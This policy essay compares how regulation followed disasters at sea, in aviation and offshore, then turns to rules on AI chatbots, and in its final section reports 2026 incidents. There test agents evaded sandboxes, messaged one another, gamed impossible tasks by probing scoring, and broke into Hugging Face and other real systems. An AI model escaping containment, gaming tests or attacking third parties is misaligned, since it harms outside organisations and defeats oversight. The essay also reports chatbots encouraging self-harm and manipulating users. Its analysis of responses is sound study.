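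The Maritime Executive's *Ice Patrol* says no ship has reported losing lives or property to an iceberg outside that boundary, though many have hit icebergs inside it. The US Coast Guard, which runs the patrol, says in gCaptain's *International Ice Patrol Kicks Off Annual North Atlantic Season* that no ship that heeded the warnings had hit an iceberg in 102 years. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since more than 1,500 icebergs entered the shipping lanes in 2014 alone. Ships' radar must have helped, but it does not explain why the collisions happened inside the boundary.

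The patrol, a response to the *Titanic*, covers one hazard in one stretch of ocean. In 1959 the Danish ship *Hans Hedtoft* hit an iceberg off southern Greenland, outside the patrol's area, and all 95 people aboard died. Icebergs return to the patrol's area every spring, though, and a narrow measure can still be worth having when its hazard recurs.

Wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction, is another recurring hazard. Its most dangerous form near airports is the microburst, a column of sinking air that spreads out when it hits the ground. An aircraft flying through one meets a headwind, then a downdraught, then a tailwind. If a 25-knot headwind becomes a 25-knot tailwind within seconds, the aircraft can lose 50 knots of airspeed while too low to recover.

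On 2 August 1985 Delta Air Lines flight 191 flew into a microburst while landing at Dallas-Fort Worth, and 137 people died. The National Weather Service counts the crash as the third in the United States in ten years in which a microburst killed more than 100 people. The meteorologist Ted Fujita had identified the danger after the first, but other meteorologists thought downdraughts weakened before reaching the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. So the Delta crash sped up work that already had a scientific basis.

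The FAA's *Airborne Low-Altitude Windshear Equipment and Training Requirements* (September 1988) made airlines install warning equipment and train their pilots. Radar that could detect microbursts near airports took longer. In 1990 the NTSB reported that the FAA had ordered 47 of these radars, with the first due in 1993.

Charlotte, North Carolina, had not yet received its radar when a USAir jet crashed in a microburst there in July 1994, killing 37 people. The NTSB found that a regional weather radar would have shown the storm developing about 19 minutes earlier, but the FAA's meteorologist in Atlanta could not get its data.

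UCAR, a research consortium whose scientists helped develop the warning systems, says wind shear has caused no American airline crash in the more than 25 years since the systems were fully deployed. The three large crashes between 1975 and 1985 were about five years apart. At that rate, the chance of 25 years without another would be about 1 in 150. Training, airborne warnings and airport radar all arrived within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

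### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

On 31 August 1986 a small private aeroplane strayed into controlled airspace near Los Angeles and hit an Aeroméxico airliner over the suburb of Cerritos, killing 82 people. Congress responded by requiring larger airliners to carry collision-avoidance equipment, known as TCAS, by the end of 1993. The FAA had been developing the equipment since 1981, so the accident sped up its adoption but did not determine its design.

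TCAS can issue an instruction to climb or descend only if the other aircraft is transmitting its height, and the private aeroplane at Cerritos was not. The FAA therefore also required aircraft near large airports to transmit their height. No large American airliner was in a fatal mid-air collision from the 1993 deadline until the Washington collision of 2025, which happened too low for TCAS to issue instructions.

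But TCAS also gave pilots a second source of orders. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a Boeing cargo aircraft with two were both flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller then repeated his order, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

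Either set of orders alone would probably have kept the two planes apart. The collision happened at 34,890 feet. Without TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev would have passed above the Boeing.

German investigator BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) found the international rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority. The report also blamed the Swiss air traffic company, which for years had tolerated one controller working alone at night while a colleague rested. On the night of the collision, maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and a visual warning on the controller's screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the conflict two minutes before the collision but could not reach Zurich by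 phone.

Regulators had already had a warning on 31 January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people received the same kind of conflicting orders and missed each other by 35 feet (Albright, 2012, *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*). Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, was preparing a safety bulletin when the Überlingen collision happened. The first case in *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002) is about a controller whose instruction contradicted the equipment.

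Three months after the collision, the German investigators asked ICAO to make pilots follow TCAS regardless of what a controller says. ICAO tightened its procedures in late 2003, but in May 2004 the investigators were still asking for uniform, unambiguous rules. The new procedure depends on both crews obeying TCAS. Engineers later improved the software so that it can help when one crew flies the wrong way, by reversing its orders sooner.

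### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988 gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The night shift had probably started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. Fire then burst the gas pipelines connecting Piper Alpha to other platforms, and 167 people died.

Some of the response was specific to the accident, such as a 1989 regulation that required emergency shut-off valves on pipelines. But Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which reported in 1990, also recommended a new kind of regulation, under which each operator would identify its own platform's hazards and show how it would control them. Inspectors had previously enforced one rigid set of rules on every platform, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991).

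A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular use. Regulations made in 1992 required operators of British offshore installations to show that their safety management was adequate and that they would reduce the risk of major accidents as far as was reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace regulator, assessed each case. From the end of November 1995, it was illegal to run an installation without an accepted safety case.

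The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) examined the risk estimates in 13 safety cases. The estimates implied four deaths a year across the 13 installations before the operators' planned improvements and 1.19 after them, a fall of about 70%. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the fall.

These numbers are the operators' own forecasts, so they do not show that fewer people died. The HSE also warned that other laws, business decisions and the shock of Piper Alpha had probably contributed. Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies. Nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and ten of the other 12 mainly credited Cullen's report. The industry had spent roughly £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion on complying by the end of 1995.

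Drilling companies complained that the rules responded to a fire on a production platform and had little relevance to them. That complaint has looked weaker since 2010, when an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico. Charles Woolfson, a critic of the industry, made the opposite complaint, arguing that companies used the language of "goal-setting" to resist any rule with a specific target.

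### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking fuel had reached an exposed hot pipe, according to Haddon-Cave's *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Haddon-Cave, who led the official Nimrod Review of 2009, thought the aircraft's safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

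The people preparing the Nimrod safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the work became a "paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise" and missed the main dangers. Many other military safety cases were too long, obscurely written and poor at separating major hazards from minor ones. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that consultants charged more than £3 million for part of the Nimrod work. It also quotes Cullen's later remark that safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk".

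A safety case can thus rely too heavily on an aircraft's past success. Thirty years without this fire were weak evidence that the fuel system was safe, because engineers had modified it over that time. The offshore regime had an outside regulator that could refuse to let a platform operate, while the Ministry of Defence both operated the Nimrod and accepted its safety case. The ministry accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations and set up a separate aviation regulator in 2010, according to the UK MAA's *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014). It rejected a proposal to rename safety cases "risk cases", which might have discouraged people from assuming from the start that a system was safe.

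### Studies of many disasters

The best statistical evidence on learning from accidents comes from American coal mines. Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) uses federal data on 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006. A summary from BYU, his university, reports that a fatal accident made another at the same mine about 85% less likely over the next two years. The effect then faded and was gone after about five years. A minor accident made a fatal one 7% less likely, but only for a year.

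The 85% figure is probably based on only a few accidents. Madsen says an average mine has a fatal accident once in 250 years. At that rate, the 938 accidents would be followed by only seven or eight more at the same mines within two years, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. These mines were probably more dangerous than average, so the real numbers may be higher, but some mines may have closed or cut production.

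Each fatal accident also reduced the risk at other American mines by 2.5% to 3%. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction prevents about one a year, whereas an 85% reduction at one average mine prevents about one every 300 years. The effect at other mines grew stronger after three or four years. The BYU summary attributes this to tighter regulation, but Madsen's data could not establish the reason.

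He suggests that mines lose the lessons of accidents because workers leave. At the industry's annual turnover of 37%, only a tenth of the workers would remain after five years if departures were random. A written rule stays in place after they leave, which is a good argument for making one while people still remember the accident.

Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* (2006) studied lawmakers instead of companies, tracing news coverage, congressional hearings and legislation after aviation disasters, earthquakes and hurricanes in the United States. Earthquakes produced more learning than hurricanes, partly because engineers and scientists were organised and had proposals ready. The wind-shear reforms fit this pattern, since Fujita's research came before the Delta crash. But Birkland measured changes in policy and in what people said about it, and those changes may not have saved lives.

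Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese question whether a disaster shows that regulation failed. Their chapter in *Regulatory Breakdown* (2012) followed the financial crisis, the Gulf oil spill and a West Virginia mine explosion that killed 29 people. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Breakdown in the United States*, they argue that critics and lawmakers usually blame regulation first, and that reform is not always needed or wise. If a rule allows a small risk, a disaster will occasionally happen even when everyone obeys it. Their argument for studying the cause first is sound, but it does not show how often reforms after disasters are mistaken.

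*Policy Shock*, by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, uses case studies to compare how industrialised democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Responses ranged from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to new incentives, disclosure requirements, reorganised agencies and stricter standards. In a 2017 chapter, *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, Bennear gives an example of preparing for too mild a disaster. New Orleans had levees designed for "standard" hurricanes, and Hurricane Katrina was much stronger. Case studies like these can explain how governments respond but cannot measure how much safer each response makes people.

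### Crisis laws that expire

The legal scholar Roberta Romano wants laws passed after financial crises to include sunset provisions, which make a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. As The Regulatory Review summarises her argument, these provisions give lawmakers a second chance to "get it right" once the immediate pressure has eased. Giannetti (2026) notes that politicians and regulators may add badly designed rules after a crisis to look decisive, though she leaves open whether complex regulation does more harm than good overall.

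John Coffee, another legal scholar, replied in 2012 that the industry stays interested after public attention fades. If a rule has a sunset clause, the industry only has to block its renewal to end it. The mines Madsen studied were as dangerous as before within about five years, so a rule with a five-year sunset could expire just when people had stopped worrying.

Bank regulation offers some evidence for the reply. Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz (2022) compared 91 American banking groups before and after Congress loosened the post-crisis rules in 2018. The large banks that benefited took on more risk, earned higher profits and spent less on compliance. But those rules had no general expiry date, so legislators can also weaken permanent laws after attention fades. The study's data end in early 2020, and it does not settle whether the extra risk was worth the savings.

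The dispute depends heavily on what happens to a rule if nobody acts. If a review leaves the rule in force until someone shows that it does harm, the industry has less power than it would under automatic expiry, but a bad rule may also stay in place. Scheduling a review also does not ensure that the reviewers reach the right answer. EASA reviewed its two-person cockpit recommendation and weakened it in 2016, then reversed that change ten years later.

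### Which features have evidence behind them

Measures that warn people about a recurring hazard have the strongest record. The Ice Patrol, wind-shear warnings and TCAS are all quite narrow, but each has worked against a hazard that has come up many times.

The evidence for rules stated as outcomes is weaker. Offshore safety cases led operators to plan large improvements, but such rules failed for the Nimrod aircraft and the walls of Grenfell Tower when nobody competent checked the evidence. Independent checking therefore seems essential, though no study here compares otherwise similar safety cases with and without it.

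Testing a rule for side effects is plausibly useful and often cheap. An inclining test would have exposed the *Eastland*'s instability, and a simulator exercise with contradictory orders could have revealed the gap in the TCAS procedures before Überlingen. But these are hindsight judgements about single cases, and nobody has compared a large group of rules tested this way with a group of untested ones.

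The case for scheduled review is also only plausible, because no study cited here measures whether it reduces accidents. Reviewers need something to compare a rule's results with. *Regulatory Policy*, a study of how American agencies review their own rules, identifies the lack of control groups as an important barrier to review at the Environmental Protection Agency. A government could create a control group by phasing in a rule at similar sites, with each site's start date chosen by lot. The staggered ferry deadlines of the 1990s did not provide such a comparison, because the ferries least likely to survive damage had to comply first.

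## AI rules already written after a first visible harm

### The alleged deaths

Most AI laws are too new to judge by their results, but some were written after a visible harm, so their requirements can be compared with what went wrong. The clearest examples are laws on companion chatbots, which are AI programs that people talk to as friends, mentors or romantic partners.

In October 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a service where users design their own chatbot characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had grown attached to a chatbot that played a romantic partner. A second suit that December concerned a 17-year-old known as J.F. According to an account quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), one Character.AI chatbot brought up self-harm to him as a way to cope with sadness, and another suggested that murder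 could be an acceptable response to his parents' rules.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI over his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods that he used, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). They also say ChatGPT first helped him with homework and later took the place of human company.

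These are the families' claims, not court findings, and the cases differ in important ways. J.F.'s case involved violence against others as well as self-harm. ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant, while Character.AI's chatbots are characters that users talk to and role-play with.

New York enacted its law in May 2025, three months before the Raine suit, so legislators could not have written it in response to that case. California's SB 243 followed in October. Neither law was in force when these teenagers came to harm.

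### What New York and California required

*New York Senate Bill S3008C* (New York State Legislature, 2025) and *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025) impose similar duties on operators, but the California bill adds some for users they know are minors.

| Duty | Alleged problem it addresses | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Users treat it as a person | Users who know what it is and become attached anyway |
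| Crisis protocol, with referral to a hotline | Chatbots that encourage or mishandle talk of suicide | Encouraging violence against others, or isolation from family |
| Reminder every three hours to take a break (California, known minors) | Very long conversations | Many shorter conversations |
| Limits on sexual material (California, known minors) | Sexual exchanges with children | Romantic role play, and much sexual text |

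New York requires a notice to every user at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. In California, adults must get a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human. California's crisis protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal content, while New York's must detect and address users' suicidal talk. California's requirement is closer to what the Raines allege.

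New York's definition of an AI companion may be too narrow. It covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about feelings and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes systems designed and marketed primarily for efficiency, research or technical help. A Character.AI character fits the definition well, but OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT falls outside it. California exempts a chatbot only if people use it solely for purposes such as customer service or research, so its law is more likely to cover an assistant that a teenager treats as a friend.

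An earlier version of SB 243 would have barred rewarding users at unpredictable intervals and encouraging them to use the chatbot more, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The enacted law includes neither ban. Legislators had therefore considered a possible cause of heavy use before settling on reminders.

From July 2027, operators in California must report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. The count could rise because more users are in distress, detection has improved or the service has grown, so it will be weak evidence of whether the law works.

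### Whether the reminders help

The New York legislator Alex Bores said in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know a chatbot is an AI but begin to react as if it were human. He said the notice interrupts their growing attachment by reminding them that they are talking to an AI.

According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that such reminders help, because people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to. Some confide in a chatbot precisely because it will not judge or tease them, and confiding strengthens attachment.

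They also warn that a reminder may make a lonely person feel more alone. In the worst case, it could encourage a wish to leave this world and join the chatbot, a wish one young person expressed in a final message before suicide. If they are right, the notice creates a new risk for the users it is most meant to protect. But their February 2026 paper is an opinion based on earlier research, and they did not test the notices the laws require. They call for studies of when to send reminders and when to pause them.

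*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a forum post that fits their first point. The post's writer had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with an AI companion and knew it was not human, but still grieved when an update made it colder. This is only one person's account.

Break reminders may also address the wrong pattern of use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. The researchers corrected statistically for the almost two-thirds who did not return, but a survey cannot establish that the chatbots caused the decline. If they did, the harm could build up over months in someone who never talks to a chatbot for three hours at a time.

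Chatbots may also counteract the reminder. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit in which five of six major companion apps used guilt, fear of missing out or similar tactics when users said goodbye. These tactics increased engagement, and SB 243 did not ban them. The paper also cites a three-week trial with 183 people in which word games were more habit-forming than an AI companion, so companion chatbots may not be addictive in themselves.

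### Adam's Law

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The law deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors (CalMatters, *SB 1119*, 2026). California replaced those duties almost ten months before the first reports under SB 243 were due.

The law is named after the Raine case, but much of its content came from earlier proposals. In October 2025, hours after signing SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media*. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual exchanges. Newsom feared it would amount to a ban on chatbots for all minors.

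Common Sense Media, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). They dropped the measure after other child-safety groups objected, and SB 1119 built on its framework. OpenAI, the defendant in the Raine suit, publicly supported the new law.

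National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes the law's main duties, most of which start in July 2027. Operators must check users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, children can use the chatbot for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and it does not send them push notifications or draw on earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings, with some exceptions on memory for users aged 16 and over. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest or encouraging a child to harm others.

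Those measures cover the J.F. allegations and the manipulative farewells much better than SB 243 did. Adam's Law also requires a documented risk assessment before an operator releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. The assessment resembles a safety case because operators must look for dangers beyond those alleged in lawsuits. Independent audits provide the outside check that the Nimrod's safety case lacked, but chatbots already on the market do not need their first audit until 2029.

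Some of the new duties could cause harm of their own. A chatbot that cannot use earlier conversations may miss that a child talked about self-harm the day before. A time limit could cut off a child in distress unless the operator makes an exception. Notifying parents could save a child whose parents don't know about the danger, but another child may stop confiding for fear of being reported. Nobody has measured these effects, but operators could test for the first two before July 2027.

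Adam's Law mostly does not cover adults. The Assembly committee cites a Stanford study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. The study found that chatbots approved of deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. It also found that a single conversation made participants less willing to repair a quarrel, an effect that a daily time limit would not prevent.

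### Sexualised images

In early January 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Many of the images appeared publicly on X, Musk's social network.

The European Union was already revising its AI Act. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* reports that the European Commission had announced the revision the previous autumn, reportedly under American pressure to loosen the rules. The Commission's proposal did not ban AI-generated intimate imagery, but legislators added a ban, which applies from 2 December 2026. The Grok episode probably explains the ban, though not the wider revision.

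A ban limited to "nudify" apps, which companies sell for undressing people in photographs, would have missed Grok, a general-purpose chatbot. The EU can cover both by targeting a kind of image. But its ban still applies only to AI, and a picture made by hand in ordinary editing software can hurt its victim just as much.

Another EU law, a 2024 directive on violence against women, covers some of that gap. It requires member states to criminalise the sharing of manipulated, sexually explicit images without consent by June 2027, whatever tool produced them. But prosecuting people who share images is slow, and a chatbot can produce thousands in a day, so it makes sense to regulate the tool as well.

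Many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis or underwear. If regulators take "intimate" to mean only nudity and sexual acts, the ban will not cover many of the images that caused the outcry.

### The AI Act's computing threshold

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses and set strict rules for others, such as screening job applicants. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. The same model could screen applicants, write software or give medical advice, so it did not fit a law organised by use. EU governments had started discussing general-purpose systems in 2021, but ChatGPT's popularity, rather than an accident, led legislators to write a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

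Under the EU AI Act, every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU has some transparency duties. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the company must also test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

The threshold was close to the largest models of the time. According to unofficial estimates that the Assembly committee cites, OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on about 25,000 chips for nearly 100 days. If each chip carried out 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total was:

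25,000 chips × 100 days × 86,400 seconds × 10¹⁴ operations = about 2 × 10²⁵

Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. If better training methods halved the computing needed for the same ability every year, an equally capable model would need about 5 × 10²⁴ operations two years later. That is half the threshold, so the presumption would no longer cover it.

This does no harm if models of GPT-4's ability prove safe, but it matters if a dangerous ability first appears in a very large model and later becomes possible in small ones. A model can also become more capable after training, when a company gives it more computing time for each answer or connects it to other software, and a count of training operations doesn't reflect most of that gain.

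Ships outgrew the British lifeboat table in much the same way, but the AI Act is easier to correct. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and it can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. But officials have to recognise the danger first, and companies usually know their models better than officials do.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of very large AI models assess the risk of catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so.

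Falling costs could also have exempted new models that exceeded the bill's computing threshold, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Analysts at the Center for a New American Security projected that the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would drop below $100 million within a year and a half.

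An early draft partly addressed this problem by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one above the computing threshold. Legislators removed that clause under political pressure by the summer of 2024. The clause would have been harder to apply than the threshold, because developers can estimate computing use before training but may not know how well a model performs until afterward.

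Newsom's warning was sound, but it supports widening the bill more than vetoing it, because the largest models were still the most likely to show new abilities first. A year later he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers but drops the cost condition.

### Alarm and attention

AI regulation as a whole may be driven more by public interest in AI than by fear of it, even though the chatbot laws followed deaths allegedly linked to chatbots and the EU's image ban followed a scandal. An online analysis of the years 2015 to 2025 compared a large database of news articles with Google searches and a hand-made list of regulatory events. Regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's launch to one a month afterwards, during the most positive sustained coverage of AI in the data.

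The amount of news coverage did not help predict regulation once the analysis accounted for how often people searched for AI. Public interest seemed to come before favourable coverage. This is some evidence against the idea that alarming news drives AI law.

However, the evidence is thin. Those monthly rates imply only about 50 regulatory events in eleven years, all chosen by one person. Nearly all of the increase followed a single product launch, so the before-and-after comparison is close to a single observation. The author also found the tests inconclusive on whether attention leads to regulation or whether laws, coverage and AI capabilities were simply rising together. Averages can also hide exceptions, so the analysis could be right about AI law in general even though Adam's Law is named after a boy who died.

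### The case for narrow rules

Some people think legislators should stick to harms that have already happened. A lawsuit or a scandal gives legislators details they can check, such as what a chatbot wrote and to whom. A rule against a speculative danger may impose costs for years without preventing anything. The Regulatory Review says that officials in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, and neglected the danger of exploding boilers.

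Broad rules can also take away something useful, as Newsom argued about AB 1064 when he said that teenagers needed to learn to use AI safely. A narrower measure he signed in 2026 bans toys containing chatbots for children under 16, but only for four years, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. Legislators will have to reconsider the ban when it expires.

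In January 2026, less than two weeks after SB 243 took effect, a Senate committee considered a bill to tighten it. Industry groups objected that there was "no demonstrated need" and that nobody had yet seen how the original law worked. They had a financial interest in delay, but they were right about the lack of evidence.

Past harm is a poor guide, though, when a technology changes quickly. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), published by AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, warns that regulators tend to manage the risks they already know and may give the public a false sense of security. A legislature that acted only on demonstrated harms would have had no reason to regulate AI agents until some broke into outside companies' computers in 2026. Waiting for the first case is a bad policy when the harm could be very large or hard to reverse.

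The choice also depends on how easily a government can correct a rule. Writing in The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that regulators should collect evidence and revise rules continually, rather than wait or try to get everything right at once, though they admit that institutions usually prefer stability. California did revise its chatbot law within a year, but without results from the first version. It could learn more from the next version by having operators randomly vary the timing of reminders and compare what happens to users, under ethical supervision.

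## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the rules proposed after them

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running programs and acting on the results with little human direction. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Although nobody had told them to, hundreds of the agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers.

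OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no connection to the internet or to one another. The company let investigators from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, work on site for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files despite the sandboxes, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

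No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents stuck on an impossible task looked for ways to get a passing score without solving it. They soon worked out the expected answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not check how agents found their answers, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

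OpenAI had warnings before the attack. In late May, about six weeks earlier, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service they were using to communicate. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the crash did not know about the messages, and by 8 July agents were exchanging them again. The repair was too specific to the crash, because it closed the routes that staff knew about but left the agents with the same impossible tasks.

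Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day.

### Incidents at Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained access to real organisations' systems. Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter that Anthropic began the review two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that the earliest of the three had gone unnoticed for about three months. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

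These incidents happened differently from OpenAI's. One outside company built all four tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although, according to its instructions, Claude had no access. Each attack involved only one agent. In the most serious one, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it took them for part of a simulation. After a longer study, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and a later assessment also attributed the incidents to the models' behaviour. Claude had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with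 clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A regulator who wrote a rule in early August, relying on the July explanation, would have had good reason to blame only badly configured tests.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test where testers had deliberately given it internet access. A rule requiring sealed sandboxes would not have covered that case. Two days later, a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office (2026) named Meta alongside Anthropic, and Google has also disclosed an incident.

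### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused part of its training for about two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. It strengthened its sandboxes and extended automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to more training and tests. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

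Much of this extended safeguards OpenAI already had. The company calculates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it had not been running monitors on these tests. In a later experiment, agents were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI added the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT. As at the Asch Building and the Station nightclub, people knew of useful protections but had not applied them where the disaster happened.

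Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, some higher-risk training. External testers now have to seal and check the sandbox, confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor it as it works. Confirming that a task has a solution is probably the most useful step beyond cyber tests, since it removes one reason to cheat in any kind of task.

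Repairing flawed training exercises might reduce several kinds of harm at once. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and tampered with its own scoring. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a scoring program. This was one experiment in simulated settings, though, and Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the only cause of its incidents.

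### What governments did

By late November no federal proposal for mandatory rules had become law, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary for AI companies and their business partners. Several of the best-known measures are older than the break-in. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a bill introduced on 25 June. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the bill on 23 July, but a draft is dated 13 July, which Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes was three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill introduced on 23 July, grew out of a June draft. The break-in helped promote these bills, much as the *Exxon Valdez* spill helped pass the Oil Pollution Act, but it did not determine their contents.

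| Measure | Status | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' sandbox and monitoring rules | In use since summer 2026 | Mainly escape from tests |
| OpenAI's call for a safety case before each frontier training run | Proposal | Harms in general, if the case covers more than escape |
| White House Accord, on internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Harms in general |
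| California SB 53, on safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic harms in general |
| Illinois SB 315, on yearly independent audits | Audits from 2028 | Harms in general, through compliance checks |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025, on certification by private bodies | Older than the break-ins | Harms in general |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Before Congress | Loss of control, but not during tests |
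| FRONTIER Act, on audits, incident reports and risk assessment | Before Congress | Catastrophic harms in general |
| American AI Security Act, on government review before release | Before Congress | Cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons |

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley promoted a planned bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). In November, 26 members of the House founded an AI safety caucus, citing the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an inquiry into AI companies.

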